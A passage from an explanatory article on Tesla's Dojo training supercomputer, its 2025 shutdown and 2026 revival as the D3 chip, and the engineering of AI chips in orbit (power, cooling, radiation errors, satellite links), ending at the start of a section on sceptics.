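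Even as production began, Musk presented Dojo partly as insurance against a shortage of Nvidia GPUs. Tesla planned to spend more than $1 billion on it by the end of 2024, but he said the company might not need Dojo if Nvidia could deliver enough GPUs (Hetzner, 2023, *Elon Musk says Tesla will spend $1 billion to build a 'Dojo'*). Morgan Stanley estimated that Dojo could add $500 billion to Tesla's value, according to Fortune (2023). Fortune also reported that December that Venkataramanan had left. Peter Bannon, another of the D1's designers, took over the project.

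In January 2024 Musk told investors that Dojo "is working, and it is doing training jobs", but called it "a long shot" (CleanTechnica, 2024). On the same call he said Tesla was placing large orders for Nvidia GPUs as a hedge (Insider Monkey's *Tesla, Inc. (NASDAQ:TSLA) Q4 2023 Earnings Call Transcript*). Tesla hasn't said which networks Dojo trained or how much of the total work it did. The first Dojo supercomputer used both D1 chips and Nvidia GPUs, according to BusinessGhana's *Elon Musk confirms shutdown of Tesla Dojo an evolutionary dead end*.

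The seven ExaPODs planned for Palo Alto would have had about 11% of the computing power that Tesla's Cortex cluster in Austin had by July 2025. Cortex had the equivalent of 67,000 Nvidia H100s, according to Fortune (2025). An H100 does about 1 PFLOPS at 16 bits, so the seven ExaPODs would have matched about 7,700. Tesla may have built more ExaPODs elsewhere, or never finished the seven.

### The shutdown

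Dojo 2 was to use a new chip, D2. At AI Day 2022 Tesla expected it to bring a tenfold improvement, and D2 was supposed to fix D1's data-flow bottlenecks (Bellan, *Tesla shuts down Dojo, the AI training supercomputer*, 2025). In July 2025 Musk still expected Dojo 2 to be "operating at scale" in 2026 with the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s (Equibles, *Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026).

About two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that Musk had ordered the project shut down. Bannon was leaving, about 20 people had recently gone to a new company called DensityAI, and Tesla was moving the rest to other computing projects (Bloomberg Law, *Tesla Disbands Dojo Supercomputer Team, Unwinding Key AI Effort*, 2025). DensityAI's founders were Venkataramanan, Bill Chang and Ben Floering (Abdullahi, *Tesla Ends Dojo Supercomputer Project, Focuses on Next-Gen AI Chips*, 2025). Tesla had therefore lost several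 of the people who understood the machine best, including Chang, who had given the 2022 talk on the Dojo system, and Floering, who had co-authored *The Microarchitecture of DOJO, Tesla's Exa-Scale Computer* (Talpes, Sarma and colleagues, 2023).

Musk explained the decision in two posts on X. In one, reproduced in TechNews (2026), he wrote that it made no sense for Tesla to "scale two quite different AI chip designs", and that SI5, SI6 and their successors would be excellent for inference and "at least pretty good for training". In the other, he said that all paths had "converged to AI6" (now SI6), which made Dojo 2 "an evolutionary dead end". Dojo 3, he said, would arguably live on as a board with many SI6 chips.

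### A sensible merger or a failed design?

The economic case for merging the chip lines is strong. An ExaPOD used only 3,000 D1s, so seven would use 21,000. If a chip cost $500 million to develop (an illustrative figure), that would add about $24,000 to the cost of each D1, but only $500 to the cost of each robot chip if Tesla made a million of them. SemiAnalysis raised this problem in 2021, but argued that Dojo would still be worth the money if it brought Tesla's robotaxis forward by even six months. By 2025, Tesla could get that benefit from Nvidia's chips.

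Musk had suggested combining Dojo 3 with SI6 on the July call, before Bloomberg's report, so he didn't invent the idea of a merger to explain the departures.

Musk's account explains why Tesla would drop Dojo 3 as a separate chip, but it is less convincing for Dojo 2. Dojo 2 was due in 2026, while SI6 was years away and even SI5 was not expected in volume before the end of 2026. If Tesla had been happy with Dojo 2, it could have finished it and merged the designs afterwards. Instead, it had to rely on Nvidia to fill the gap. Electrek (2025) doubted Musk's account for a similar reason, pointing out that only a month earlier he had written, "Dojo 2 is good, but Dojo 3 will be great."

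The loss of 20 engineers may have forced the decision, or they may have left because they could see it coming. Either way, the merger was a reasonable response to Dojo's problems. Tesla's engineers had built a working chip in the D1 and solved some very hard problems in packaging, power and cooling, but Dojo was late, had missed its targets as far as anyone outside Tesla can tell, and had failed to end the company's reliance on Nvidia.

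### What had changed by January 2026

On 18 January 2026, Musk wrote that Tesla would restart work on Dojo 3 now that the design of SI5, then called AI5, was "in good shape" (Whitley, 2026, *Musk says Tesla will restart work on chip project Dojo3*). This fits his argument about limited resources, because SI5 was about three months from tape-out and some of its designers would soon be free for other work.

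TechSpot's *Tesla restarts Dojo AI project after shutdown* (2026) also mentions the Samsung contract for SI6 as part of what had changed. But that contract was signed before the shutdown, so it can't explain why Musk changed his mind.

Dojo's purpose had changed the most. Tesla built the first Dojo to train driving software in its own data centres, but Musk now wanted Dojo 3 for space, which gave Tesla a reason to develop another chip after SI6. He also had to rebuild the team, and his post invited engineers to apply by sending three bullet points on the hardest technical problems they had solved. He promised them work on "the highest volume chips in the world". If Tesla ever made Dojo 3 in such numbers, that would remove the old objection that it needed too few Dojo chips to justify their cost.

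Asked how satellites would handle training, Musk replied that "most of training is inference for the purpose of training", according to Tesla North's *Tesla's Next AI Chips Are Being Built for Space, Musk Says*. This is wrong for ordinary training, where the backward pass takes about two thirds of the arithmetic. It can be true of reinforcement learning, in which a network makes many attempts at a task and learns from the results. Producing those attempts is inference. If Tesla's use of reinforcement learning grows, it can do more of its training on chips like SI5 and SI6 and has less need for a separate training chip.

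Yet the November slides show a separate Dojo chip, D3, so Tesla is once again developing two quite different AI chip designs. D3 would use stacked HBM rather than rely on SRAM as the D1 did.

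## What is known about Dojo 3?

D3 would be a much more conventional AI chip than the D1. Tesla plans to join several chiplets in one package with HBM, much as Nvidia does with Rubin. In March 2026, Musk presented a chip called D3 as designed for orbit, so the chip is probably meant for satellites. Tesla has published no figures for it, and nothing suggests the design is nearly finished.

D3 is the name of the chip. "Dojo 3" can mean either the chip or the computer Tesla would build from it, which causes some of the confusion about what Musk has promised.

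### Dies side by side and dies in stacks

According to the slides, D3 would combine chiplets and HBM through both 2.5D and 3D packaging. 2.5D packaging usually connects side-by-side dies through a silicon base called an interposer. The interposer's wires are roughly ten times finer than those in an ordinary organic base, which leaves room for HBM's many connections.

Large interposers are expensive. Intel's alternative, EMIB, embeds small silicon bridges in an organic base, only where two dies meet. *Intel Wins Tesla Dojo Contract in Dual Supplier Strategy With Samsung Foundry* (2025), a post on a personal blog, reports that Tesla had chosen EMIB for Dojo 3, with Samsung making the chips and Intel packaging and testing them. The post appeared within days of the news that Musk had shut Dojo down, so the plan may have been cancelled along with the project. Intel's part in Terafab makes it reasonable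 to guess, but not to conclude, that the new D3 will use EMIB.

In 3D packaging, a signal between stacked dies travels a fraction of a millimetre instead of several millimetres, which saves time and energy. But stacked dies are harder to cool, because heat from the bottom die has to pass through the dies above it. DRAM also loses its stored charge faster when it is hot.

HBM is a 3D stack, so the description would fit a chip that stacks only its memory. It would also fit a more ambitious design like AMD's MI300X, a 2023 accelerator with compute dies on top of dies that hold cache and connections.

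Tesla may still use wafer-sized units. TSMC assembled the first Dojo tiles by placing 25 D1s on a carrier wafer, and its next version of that technology adds 3D stacking and HBM4, according to Tom's Hardware's *Tesla's wafer-sized Dojo processor is in production*. ServerNews calls D3 a considerable departure from the D1's architecture. The memory has certainly changed considerably, but a tile of D3s could still look much like a tile of D1s.

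### What HBM changes for training

XPU.pub reports that in an early version of Dojo, before Tesla added cards with HBM, the D1 chips did useful work only 4% of the time because they were waiting for data. XPU.pub expected a second or third Dojo to be cleaner and more conventional. D3 fits that description because its HBM would sit next to the processor.

Training with a common method takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter. D3's memory capacity is unknown, so the table uses three sizes from other chips: SI6's planned 144 GB, Rubin's 288 GB, and the 1 TB that Nvidia first showed for Rubin Ultra.

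| Memory per chip | Parameters one chip could train | Chips needed for 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 440 MB (D1) | 27 million | About 2,550 |
| 144 GB | 9 billion | 8 |
| 288 GB | 18 billion | 4 |
| 1 TB | 62 billion | 2 |

These are minimums, and in practice a company would use many more chips. But with HBM, it could choose the number based on how fast it wants to finish rather than how many chips it needs to hold the model.

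HBM is slower than SRAM. Tesla rated the SRAM in each D1 node at 400 GB per second for reads, or about 140,000 GB per second for the whole chip, seven times what a Rubin gets from its HBM. The gap matters less in training than when a chatbot answers one user, because a training chip uses each parameter for many tokens at once. With 16-bit parameters, a batch of N tokens requires about N operations per byte of parameters read. Nvidia's A100 needs around 150 operations per byte to stay busy, and a training batch usually has thousands of tokens per chip.

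Like all such chips, D3 would still have some SRAM for the data it is working on. An SRAM-based design can also work for large models. Cerebras, an American company that makes wafer-sized processors, put 44 GB of SRAM on its 2024 chip, four times as much as a Dojo tile had, and feeds in the parameters of larger models from outside. But Tesla has had trouble with a similar design, so HBM is the safer choice, although it makes Tesla dependent on the scarcest kind of memory.

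Tesla hasn't disclosed D3's compute performance, memory capacity, process node, power consumption or release date, so it could be anything from a modest chip related to SI6 to a rival to Nvidia's Feynman.

### Does "space" mean orbit?

The English on the slide was presumably close to "optimised for space, training and scale". Russian has different words for physical space (*prostranstvo*) and outer space (*kosmos*), so the translator had to choose, and ServerNews took the phrase to mean floor space.

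Reading "space" as floor space is plausible. It is normal to list floor space alongside training and scale, and Tesla promised in 2021 that the first Dojo would need only a fifth of the floor space of other systems. But ServerNews took its information from Tom's Hardware, whose headline has Dojo 3 "headed to space", so the Russian wording is one translator's interpretation and not separate evidence about the slide.

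In January 2026 Musk wrote that "AI7/Dojo3 will be space-based AI compute". On 21 March he presented Terafab, a planned chip factory, at a disused power station in Austin and referred to D3 by name. SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk announces ambitious $20B Terafab project to manufacture chips* (2026) reports that the factory would at first make inference chips for Tesla's cars and robots, and D3 chips designed specifically for AI satellites. Musk wanted 80% of Terafab's output to go to space.

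FinTech Weekly (2026) describes D3 as a high-power, radiation-hardened chip. Fortune (2026) reports that SpaceX and its AI unit, then called xAI, could use the space chip, and that Musk expected xAI to take the vast majority of the chips. These articles all cover the same presentation, so they amount to one piece of evidence. It is good evidence because Musk runs both Tesla and SpaceX and was describing this specific chip.

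Musk was describing an intention in March, and it may have changed in the eight months before the slides came out. He distinguished D3 from Tesla's inference chips by where it would work, while in the slides the difference is that D3 is for training. Both can be true if Musk wants to train networks in orbit, or if he counts the inference used in reinforcement learning as training, as he did in February.

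### What gigawatts per year counts

In February, after SpaceX had asked for permission to launch up to a million data-centre satellites, Musk said SI5 and SI6 (then AI5 and AI6) would be "fine for space at the low GW/year scale", according to Tesla North. He said "AI7/Dojo3" was for more than 10 gigawatts a year and "AI8/Dojo4" for more than 100.

A gigawatt is a billion watts, and here it measures the power the chips would draw with all of them running. Gigawatts per year therefore measures how much new computing equipment goes into service annually. If SpaceX launched 10 gigawatts a year for five years and nothing failed, it would have 50 gigawatts in orbit. Chips that did twice as much work per watt would double the computing without changing the number of gigawatts.

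Converting these targets into a number of chips requires guessing how much power each chip draws. The table uses the highest and lowest figures reported for SI5, and assumes that the Dojo chips draw about 2 kilowatts each, as a Rubin does.

| Chip | Musk's scale | Chips per year |
|---|---|---|
| SI5 and SI6 | A few gigawatts | 1.25–4 million for each gigawatt |
| SI7/Dojo 3 | More than 10 gigawatts | More than 5 million |
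| SI8/Dojo 4 | More than 100 gigawatts | More than 50 million |

The numbers would be lower if Musk was counting the power of whole satellites, which also have to run cooling and communications.

Even the first row is ambitious, since one gigawatt of SI5s is more chips than Tesla would need to put one in each of a million Optimus robots a year. Tesla expects to have 400 megawatts of training computers on the ground by the end of 2026, according to 凤凰网科技. Ten gigawatts a year would be 25 times that annually.

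Memory could be a tighter limit than processors. If each D3 had 288 GB of HBM, 5 million of them would use 1.4 billion GB, or about 3% of the world's current DRAM output. HBM takes roughly three times as much silicon per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM, so making that much would take closer to 10% of the industry's manufacturing capacity. On the same assumptions, 100 gigawatts a year would take nearly all of that capacity. This makes Terafab's plan to produce its own memory seem more reasonable, though the target doesn't look any easier to reach.

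Musk didn't explain why the scale should depend on the generation of chip, but development costs are probably part of the reason. If a special chip for space costs $500 million to design (again an illustrative figure), that adds $10,000 to each chip at 0.1 gigawatts a year but only $100 at 10 gigawatts. It therefore makes sense for the first satellites to use a chip that Tesla is making anyway. SpaceX could then start before D3 is ready, as long as chips designed for robots can survive in orbit.

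### Are SI7 and Dojo 3 the same chip?

Musk wrote SI7 (then AI7) and Dojo 3 with a slash between them, which people have interpreted differently. Tesla North's *Elon Musk* takes them to be two names for the same chip. In January, Tom's Hardware understood Dojo 3 to be a system that would use SI5, SI6 or SI7 chips. That was close to Musk's idea from the previous summer that Dojo 3 would be a board full of SI6s.

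The November slides show D3 as a separate chip with a different kind of memory, which rules out the version of Dojo 3 that uses SI5 or SI6. They don't show whether D3 is SI7. But at the shareholder meeting in December, Musk said that Tesla's cars might eventually get SI7. This suggests that D3 is a different chip, because a high-power satellite chip with HBM would be a strange choice for a car, where even SI5 may draw too much power.

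SI7 and D3 are most likely different chips of the same generation that share much of their design, perhaps including the compute units and the software. Musk also paired SI8 with Dojo 4, which suggests he was numbering generations rather than giving two names for the same chip.

### A version for the ground?

ServerNews suggests that only some versions of D3 may resist radiation, which implies that others would be for use on Earth. Chiplets would make this fairly easy, because Tesla could keep the same compute die and change the amount of memory or the die that handles outside connections. The connections might need to change because a chip in a data centre has to exchange data with thousands of others. If the protection consisted mostly of error checks and spare circuits on the compute die, an Earth version could keep them and lose only a little speed.

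A ground version would also give Tesla somewhere to find faults before it sent the chip into orbit, where nobody can easily replace it.

Tesla hasn't announced a ground version of Dojo 3, and its other plans leave little need for one. S&P Global's *Tesla and SpaceX to build advanced chip facility Terafab in Austin* (2026) describes two plants that would each make one design, one for Tesla's cars and robots and the other for data centres in space. In November Musk assigned training on the ground to SI5. Basenor's *Tesla Dojo 3 Chip Discussions Begin* describes Dojo 3 as the hardware that trains Tesla's driving software, but that was the first Dojo's purpose, and Musk had changed it three months earlier. The best argument for a ground version is the word "training" on the slide, which is weak evidence.

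### Progress since April

On 15 April 2026, Musk announced the tape-out of SI5 and said that "AI6, Dojo3 & other exciting chips" were in the works, according to Electrek's *Tesla taped out AI5 chip, Musk says*. A week later, Basenor cited a post in which Sawyer Merritt, who writes about Tesla on X, said the company had begun discussing the Dojo 3 chip. If discussions were only starting then, the engineers can't have done much in the three months since Musk restarted the project.

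The November slides are the only sign of progress since. They show that Tesla had by then settled on a general type of chip, which is one of the first decisions in a design. No tape-out, sample or foundry contract for D3 has become public. In December Musk gave shareholders dates for SI5 and Terafab, but 凤凰网科技's long account of the meeting doesn't mention Dojo 3.

D3's date can be roughly estimated if it arrives together with SI7. Musk's nine-month cycle would put SI6 in volume production in early 2028 and SI7 at the end of that year, which is also when Terafab is supposed to start volume production. The wait for SI4 and SI5 was about twice as long as Musk predicted, and doubling the wait for SI7 gives the end of 2030. D3 could easily take longer, because Tesla has never made a training chip with its own HBM and many of the engineers who built the first Dojo have left.

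## Can AI chips run in orbit?

AI chips already run in orbit, on a small scale. Starcloud, an American start-up, ran an Nvidia H100 there in late 2025, and Google ran one of its TPUs there in October 2026. Physics allows much larger satellites, although they would need huge solar panels and radiators. Radiation causes errors that are tolerable in inference but could spoil a training run. Training across several satellites also needs faster links between them than anyone has flown. Orbit therefore suits inference better than training, although Tesla's slides present D3 as a training chip.

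### Power

Above the atmosphere, sunlight carries about 1,361 watts per square metre. If solar panels face the Sun and convert 30% of its light into electricity, one megawatt takes:

1,000,000 / (1,361 × 0.30) ≈ 2,450 square metres

At 30% efficiency, the solar panels for a megawatt would cover about a third of a football pitch, but only the best and most expensive cells reach 30%. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google's plan for AI satellites, Project Suncatcher. It assumes that the solar cells on SpaceX's Starlink satellites are 22% efficient and cover 90% of the panel. At those values, a megawatt takes about 3,700 square metres of panel.

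In an ordinary low orbit, a satellite spends about a third of its time in the Earth's shadow. To run one megawatt of chips through 35 minutes of darkness, it would need about 580 kilowatt-hours of battery capacity, as much as eight electric cars have. It would also need larger panels to recharge the batteries.

A dawn–dusk orbit avoids most of this. The satellite passes close to the poles and follows the boundary between day and night, so the Sun is nearly always in view. Google Research's *Exploring a space-based, scalable AI infrastructure system design* chooses such an orbit because the near-constant sunlight reduces the need for heavy batteries. A panel there can collect up to eight times as much energy a year as one at mid-latitudes on the ground. At 650 km, the altitude in Google's example, the satellite would still cross Earth's shadow for up to 20 minutes per orbit during roughly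 three months of the year, but the operator could reduce the chips' power then.

SpaceX presented its own satellite design, AI1, in June 2026. It would have a span of 70 metres, 150 kilowatts of computing power and a liquid-cooled radiator, according to The News International's *SpaceX launches AI1 orbital satellite to power space data centers* (2026). Despite the headline, the article describes a planned satellite. The dimensions are believable. Generating 150 kilowatts would take 370 to 560 square metres of solar panels, depending on the cells, so panels running the full span would be five to eight metres wide.

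### Heat

A chip turns practically all the electricity it uses into heat. On Earth, air or water carries the heat away. In a vacuum there is nothing to carry it, so a satellite can lose heat only by radiating it, mostly as infrared light. The Stefan-Boltzmann law gives the power that a surface radiates:

P = ε × σ × A × T⁴

A is the area and T the temperature in kelvins. σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. The emissivity, ε, compares the surface with a perfect radiator. At 60 °C, or 333 kelvins, a surface with an emissivity of 0.9 radiates:

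0.9 × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × 333⁴ ≈ 630 watts per square metre

A flat radiator emits from both sides, so radiating a megawatt takes about 800 square metres of radiator. The Earth's infrared glow warms the radiator and raises the area needed by roughly 9%, to about 870 square metres. Sunlight matters more, because a white surface facing the Sun might absorb a fifth of the light, or about 270 watts per square metre. Designers therefore try to keep radiators edge-on to the Sun, which is fairly easy in a dawn–dusk orbit, where the Sun stays on the same side of the satellite.

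Because of the fourth power, a hotter radiator can be much smaller.

| Radiator temperature | Area for one megawatt, before sunlight and the Earth's warmth |
|---|---|
| 20 °C | 1,330 m² |
| 45 °C | 960 m² |
| 60 °C | 800 m² |
| 80 °C | 630 m² |
| 100 °C | 510 m² |

The chips have to be hotter than the radiator, or heat wouldn't flow to it. This limits how hot D3's radiator can run, because its HBM would lose stored charge faster at high temperatures. Memory controllers typically refresh DRAM twice as often above 85 °C, which takes time and power. A radiator at 60 °C leaves some margin, while one at 100 °C would need chips and memory designed to run unusually hot.

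The radiator is only about a third as large as the solar panels, so heat is less of an obstacle than people often suppose. The difficult part is moving the heat from a few square centimetres of silicon to hundreds of square metres of radiator. To carry away one megawatt with water that cools by 10 °C in the radiator, pumps have to move 24 litres a second for years without maintenance. A tiny meteoroid that punctures a pipe can drain the loop.

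Google would rather use heat pipes, sealed tubes in which a liquid evaporates at the hot end, condenses at the cold end and flows back through a wick. They need no pump, and a puncture disables only one pipe, but they can't carry heat as far as a pumped loop. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues describe the whole cooling system as work still to do.

Another option is to mount the chips on the back of the solar panels, which then also serve as the radiator. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes such a satellite. A panel that absorbs 90% of the sunlight takes in about 1,225 watts per square metre. The panel radiates all of this energy as heat, including the part that first passes through a chip as electricity. With an emissivity of 0.9 on both sides, the panel would settle at about 58 °C, which is cool enough for chips.

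But a chip that draws as much power as Nvidia's Rubin, 1,800 watts, would need 4.4 square metres of panel at 30% efficiency, and the design would have to spread the chip's heat over that area. It would work better with many small chips than with a few large ones. More efficient chips would help any design, because each watt saved makes the panels and the radiator smaller. *Space-CIM* (2026) therefore suggests doing calculations inside the memory, which saves the energy used to move data.

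### What radiation does to a chip

Protons trapped in Earth's magnetic field and cosmic rays from outside the solar system constantly pass through satellites. Over years, these particles leave electric charge in a chip's insulating layers. The charge changes the voltage at which transistors switch, which makes the transistors leak current and can eventually make them fail. Engineers measure the accumulated radiation dose in rads.

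A single particle can also cause a sudden error by leaving a trail of free charge, which can turn a stored 0 into a 1 or disturb a calculation. The chip usually survives, but the result may be wrong. The size of the error depends on which bit flips. In a 16-bit format common in AI, flipping the last bit of 0.5 changes it to about 0.504, while flipping the top bit of the exponent changes it to about 170 trillion trillion trillion.

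Engineers have several defences, and *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) recommends using them in layers.

Shielding reduces the accumulated dose. Ten millimetres of aluminium weighs 27 kg per square metre, so a closed box one metre on each side would need about 160 kg. That thickness stops low-energy particles, but a 67 MeV proton can penetrate about 18 mm of aluminium, and some cosmic rays go much further.

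Error-correcting codes protect memory. The chip stores extra check bits with each group of data bits, typically enough to repair one wrong bit and detect two. It can also scrub its memory, which means regularly reading through it and repairing single errors before a second one occurs in the same group.

Codes of this kind don't protect the arithmetic. A computer can do each calculation twice and compare the results, or three times and use the majority result, but that doubles or triples the power used. Neural networks can use a check that needs less power. Before multiplying two grids of numbers, the chip sums the rows of the first grid and adds the total as an extra row. In the result, the extra row should equal the sum of the other rows, apart from rounding. If it doesn't, the chip repeats the calculation.

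Satellite makers also use radiation-hardened chips, which have special circuits and materials. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026), a paper generally critical of AI computing in orbit, calls these chips "not an option" for affordable AI there because they are expensive, slower and several manufacturing generations behind. FinTech Weekly's description of D3 as radiation-hardened is therefore doubtful in the strict sense. More likely, Tesla would use an ordinary manufacturing process and add error checks and spare circuits to the chip.

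### Google's proton-beam test

The Suncatcher paper, by Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, reports the best public evidence on ordinary AI chips. They put Trillium, Google's sixth-generation TPU, and its server in a 67 MeV proton beam at the University of California, Davis. The beam covered the whole package, including the HBM stacks. During the exposure, they ran memory tests, arithmetic tests and a complete transformer.

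In a dawn–dusk orbit, behind shielding equivalent to 10 mm of aluminium, the estimated dose is about 150 rad a year, or 750 rad over a five-year mission. HBM was the part most sensitive to accumulated dose, and its stress tests showed irregularities from 2,000 rad, nearly three times the mission's dose. The chips kept passing all the other tests up to 15,000 rad, the highest dose any chip received, and none failed permanently from accumulated dose.

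Sudden errors were more of a problem. Dividing the dose per error by 150 rad a year gives the expected time between errors in orbit:

| Effect | Dose per event | Expected interval in orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Silent error in the TPU's logic or SRAM | 14–20 rad | 5–7 weeks per chip |
| HBM error that the code detects but can't correct | 44 rad | 3.5 months per chip |
| Server crash due to its RAM | 400 rad | 2.7 years per server |
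| Server crash due to its processor | 450 rad | 3 years per server |
| Crash of the TPU system | 5,000 rad | 33 years per chip |

Silent errors are the most dangerous because they go undetected. For inference, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate that a chip doing one inference a second would produce about one wrong result in 3 million, which they consider probably acceptable. Chatbots make other kinds of mistakes far more often.

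Training is more vulnerable. With 10,000 chips, a silent error would occur about every six minutes. Most would do little harm, but the chips share their adjustments after each step, so one extremely large number can spread to every copy of the network. The operator would then have to notice the damage and go back to a saved version. The paper leaves open how much these errors would matter and how well the defences would work.

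The proton test doesn't reproduce all the effects of cosmic rays, which include heavier nuclei that deposit much more charge and can destroy a circuit. At its highest intensity, the beam delivered a five-year dose in 45 seconds, and a chip may respond differently to the same dose spread over years. The results also apply to only one chip design. *AI Infrastructure in Space* notes that the kinds of error depend on a chip's architecture, memory, number formats and protection.

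### What the test suggests for Tesla's chips

Tesla has published no radiation tests. The HBM result suggests that wear is less of a concern for D3 than sudden errors, since even the most sensitive part had a comfortable margin. Trillium has 32 GB of HBM. If D3 had 288 GB, as Rubin does, and the same error rate per gigabyte as Trillium, each chip would have an uncorrectable memory error about every 12 days. A satellite with 72 chips would have one about every four hours.

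The hardware detects these errors, so the software can fetch a fresh copy of the parameters and repeat the work. This takes seconds during inference. During training, the lost data may exist nowhere else, so the satellite would have to save its progress often. D3 could also use a stronger error-correcting code, which would take up some memory capacity.

SI5 and SI6, which Musk wants to use for the first satellites, have LPDDR instead of HBM, and Google's test doesn't show how well LPDDR would work in orbit. SI6 would also have a lot of SRAM, which was among the parts of the TPU most prone to sudden errors. Tesla can protect the SRAM with check bits, and may do so even for use in cars, because a car's computer has to be reliable and cosmic rays occasionally flip bits on the ground too.

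### Why training needs satellites that fly close together

An operator could train a network on several satellites by giving each one a full copy of the network and different training examples. After every step, the satellites would combine their adjustments to keep the copies identical. For a network with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes per adjustment, each satellite's adjustments would total 140 GB, and a common method of combining them requires each satellite to send about twice that much data.

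| Link | Speed | Time to send 280 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Starlink's laser links | 100 gigabits per second | 22 seconds |
| Google's laboratory demonstration | 800 gigabits per second each way | 2.8 seconds |
| Google's target | 10,000 gigabits per second | 0.2 seconds |

A satellite with 72 Rubins might need around three seconds to process 4 million tokens, a large batch for one satellite. If it exchanged data at Starlink's speed, it would spend most of its time waiting. If operators split a network's layers between satellites, the satellites would have to exchange data even more often.

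Google's links between satellites have to be short because laser beams spread. At 5,000 km, the beam from a 10 cm telescope is at least 190 metres wide, and the receiver collects less than two millionths of a watt. Google's design sends 24 colours of light through the telescope, each carrying 400 gigabits per second, and the receiver needs about 150 times as much power. Since the power falls with the square of the distance, the satellites can be at most about 300 km apart. At very short range, the beams are narrow enough that four fit side by side in the same 10 cm at 1.25 km, and 16 at 320 metres.

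The paper's example has 81 satellites within one kilometre of a central one, with neighbours 100 to 200 metres apart. Each follows a slightly different orbit with the same period, so the group changes shape but returns to the same arrangement after every lap, without constant use of thrusters. The Earth's flattened shape disturbs this pattern, and correcting for it would take less than 3 metres per second of speed change a year for each kilometre from the centre. But nobody has flown so many satellites so close together, and debris from one collision could hit the neighbours.

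Training methods that communicate less may make close formations unnecessary. In some, each group of chips trains alone for hundreds of steps before the groups combine their results. Then 22 seconds matters little, although the network may end up slightly worse. One satellite can also do a modest training run by itself. If 72 Rubins sustained 40% of their 8-bit peak, they could repeat Meta's training of Llama 3 70B on about 15 trillion tokens in about five months, though today's leading models take far more computing.

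SpaceX's satellites should have laser links, but Google is almost alone in planning links fast enough for satellites to work on one job together, Сизов (2026) reports in *Перший супутник для центру обробки даних Google працює онлайн і пише вірші*. This is another sign that SpaceX is mainly preparing for inference. Separate satellites could still help with training by producing attempts for reinforcement learning.

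Inference needs little communication if a satellite holds the whole model. By the earlier estimates, 72 Rubin GPUs could generate about 780,000 tokens a second with a 70 GB model. At four bytes per token, that is 25 megabits per second, less than many home internet connections. Images and video need much more. A NASA mission sent 200 gigabits per second from low orbit by laser in 2023, but clouds block such beams. The satellite also has to stay in contact with the ground, directly or through other satellites, and a dawn–dusk orbit lengthens the route to some places.

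### Failures that nobody can repair

Technicians replace broken accelerators on Earth, but Agüera y Arcas and colleagues say the simplest solution in orbit is to launch spares from the start.

The number of spare chips an operator needs to launch depends on the failure rate. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024, faulty GPUs and HBM interrupted the work 220 times in 54 days. That is equivalent to about 9% of the chips failing each year, although a restart probably fixed some of them. If 9% failed for good each year, 62% would still work after five years, and the operator would have to launch 60% extra to keep full capacity until then. At 3% a year, 86% would still work and 16% extra would be enough.

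The operator can reduce these losses by running the chips hard on the ground before launch, because many faulty ones fail early. It also may not need full capacity in the fifth year, because radiation damage to the solar panels will leave less power for the chips, and newer chips will by then do more work per watt.

Failures outside the chips could be worse. A satellite with 72 accelerators loses about 1.4% of its computing capacity when one fails, but a failed pump or power converter can shut down all of them. Designers can duplicate such parts, but this adds weight. Spreading the accelerators across many small satellites would limit the damage from any one failure, but each satellite would need its own steering, communications and power electronics. Software faults are easier to handle because an independent circuit can restart a server that has stopped responding, and engineers can upload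 corrected drivers and models.

### What has flown

Starcloud launched its first satellite in November 2025 with an H100 on board. The chip was 100 times as powerful as any GPU previously in space, according to OODA Loop's *‘Greetings, earthlings’*. It ran Google's language model Gemma and trained a small model with nanoGPT, a compact training program.

Headlines wrongly called this the first AI model trained in space. ESA Φ-lab's *World breakthrough in onboard AI model training presented by Φ-lab at IGARSS* describes an earlier mission in which researchers trained a cloud-detection network aboard a D-Orbit satellite. Data Center Frontier's *Starcloud Launches Orbital AI Data Center With NVIDIA H100 GPU* more sensibly presents the milestone as running a data-centre GPU in orbit at all. Because only one GPU flew, the mission can't show how often such chips fail in orbit.

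In September, HardverFokusz.hu's *Bitcoin-bányász műholdat indít a Starcloud* (2026) reported that Starcloud planned to launch a second satellite in 2026, carrying a group of GPUs and Bitcoin-mining chips. No launch had been reported by early December.

Google's prototype launched on a SpaceX Falcon 9 on 1 October 2026. Google built it with Planet, a satellite imaging company, and it carries four TPUs, according to *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite* (Rojas, 2026). After about three weeks of checks, engineers sent a prompt to the Gemma 4 model on board, and it returned a haiku about being in space. In *We've received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite* (Beals, 2026), Google calls this the first AI response from a data-centre-class TPU in orbit.

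*Google's Suncatcher satellite runs Gemma 4 in orbit and writes a haiku* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the satellite generates at most 1 kilowatt, so it can run only one TPU at a time, for about 20 minutes. Google will test how well the TPUs withstand heat and radiation. If the tests go well, it plans to launch two more satellites in 2027, with more power and a laser link between them.

Radiation results will come slowly because of the short running time. Even if a TPU ran for 20 minutes on every orbit, it would be active only a fifth of the time. At the rates from the beam test, Google should expect about two silent errors a year. A few months without a silent error could rule out a rate ten times higher, but confirming the estimate precisely would take years.

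There are no reports yet that SpaceX has launched an AI satellite. Its new Starship rocket made its first orbital flight on 28 September, but carried Starlink satellites (Boyle, 2026, *SpaceX's Starship Rocket Does Its Job During First Orbital Flight*).

On 1 December, Nvidia and SpaceX announced Kyber Galaxy, a version of Nvidia's 72-Rubin rack for orbit. According to Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia and SpaceX Will Put Vera Rubin AI Supercomputers in Orbit*, it weighs about half a tonne, a third as much as the Earth version, and its first launch is planned for 2027. Nvidia designed it to tolerate radiation, recover from sudden errors and work without internal cables. SpaceX could therefore have powerful chips in orbit years before D3 exists.

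The half-tonne doesn't include the panels and radiators, and GeekRadar's *NVIDIA’s Kyber Galaxy fits 72 GPUs into a smaller box* (2026) points out that these and the data links will determine what the system can do. If the orbital version matches the Earth rack's 227 kilowatts, it will need about 560 square metres of panels and 180 square metres of radiators. AI1's 150 kilowatts would be two thirds of the Earth rack's power. Since a chip's power rises roughly with the cube of its clock rate, the Rubins might lose 13% of their speed at the lower power.

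### The sceptics' case

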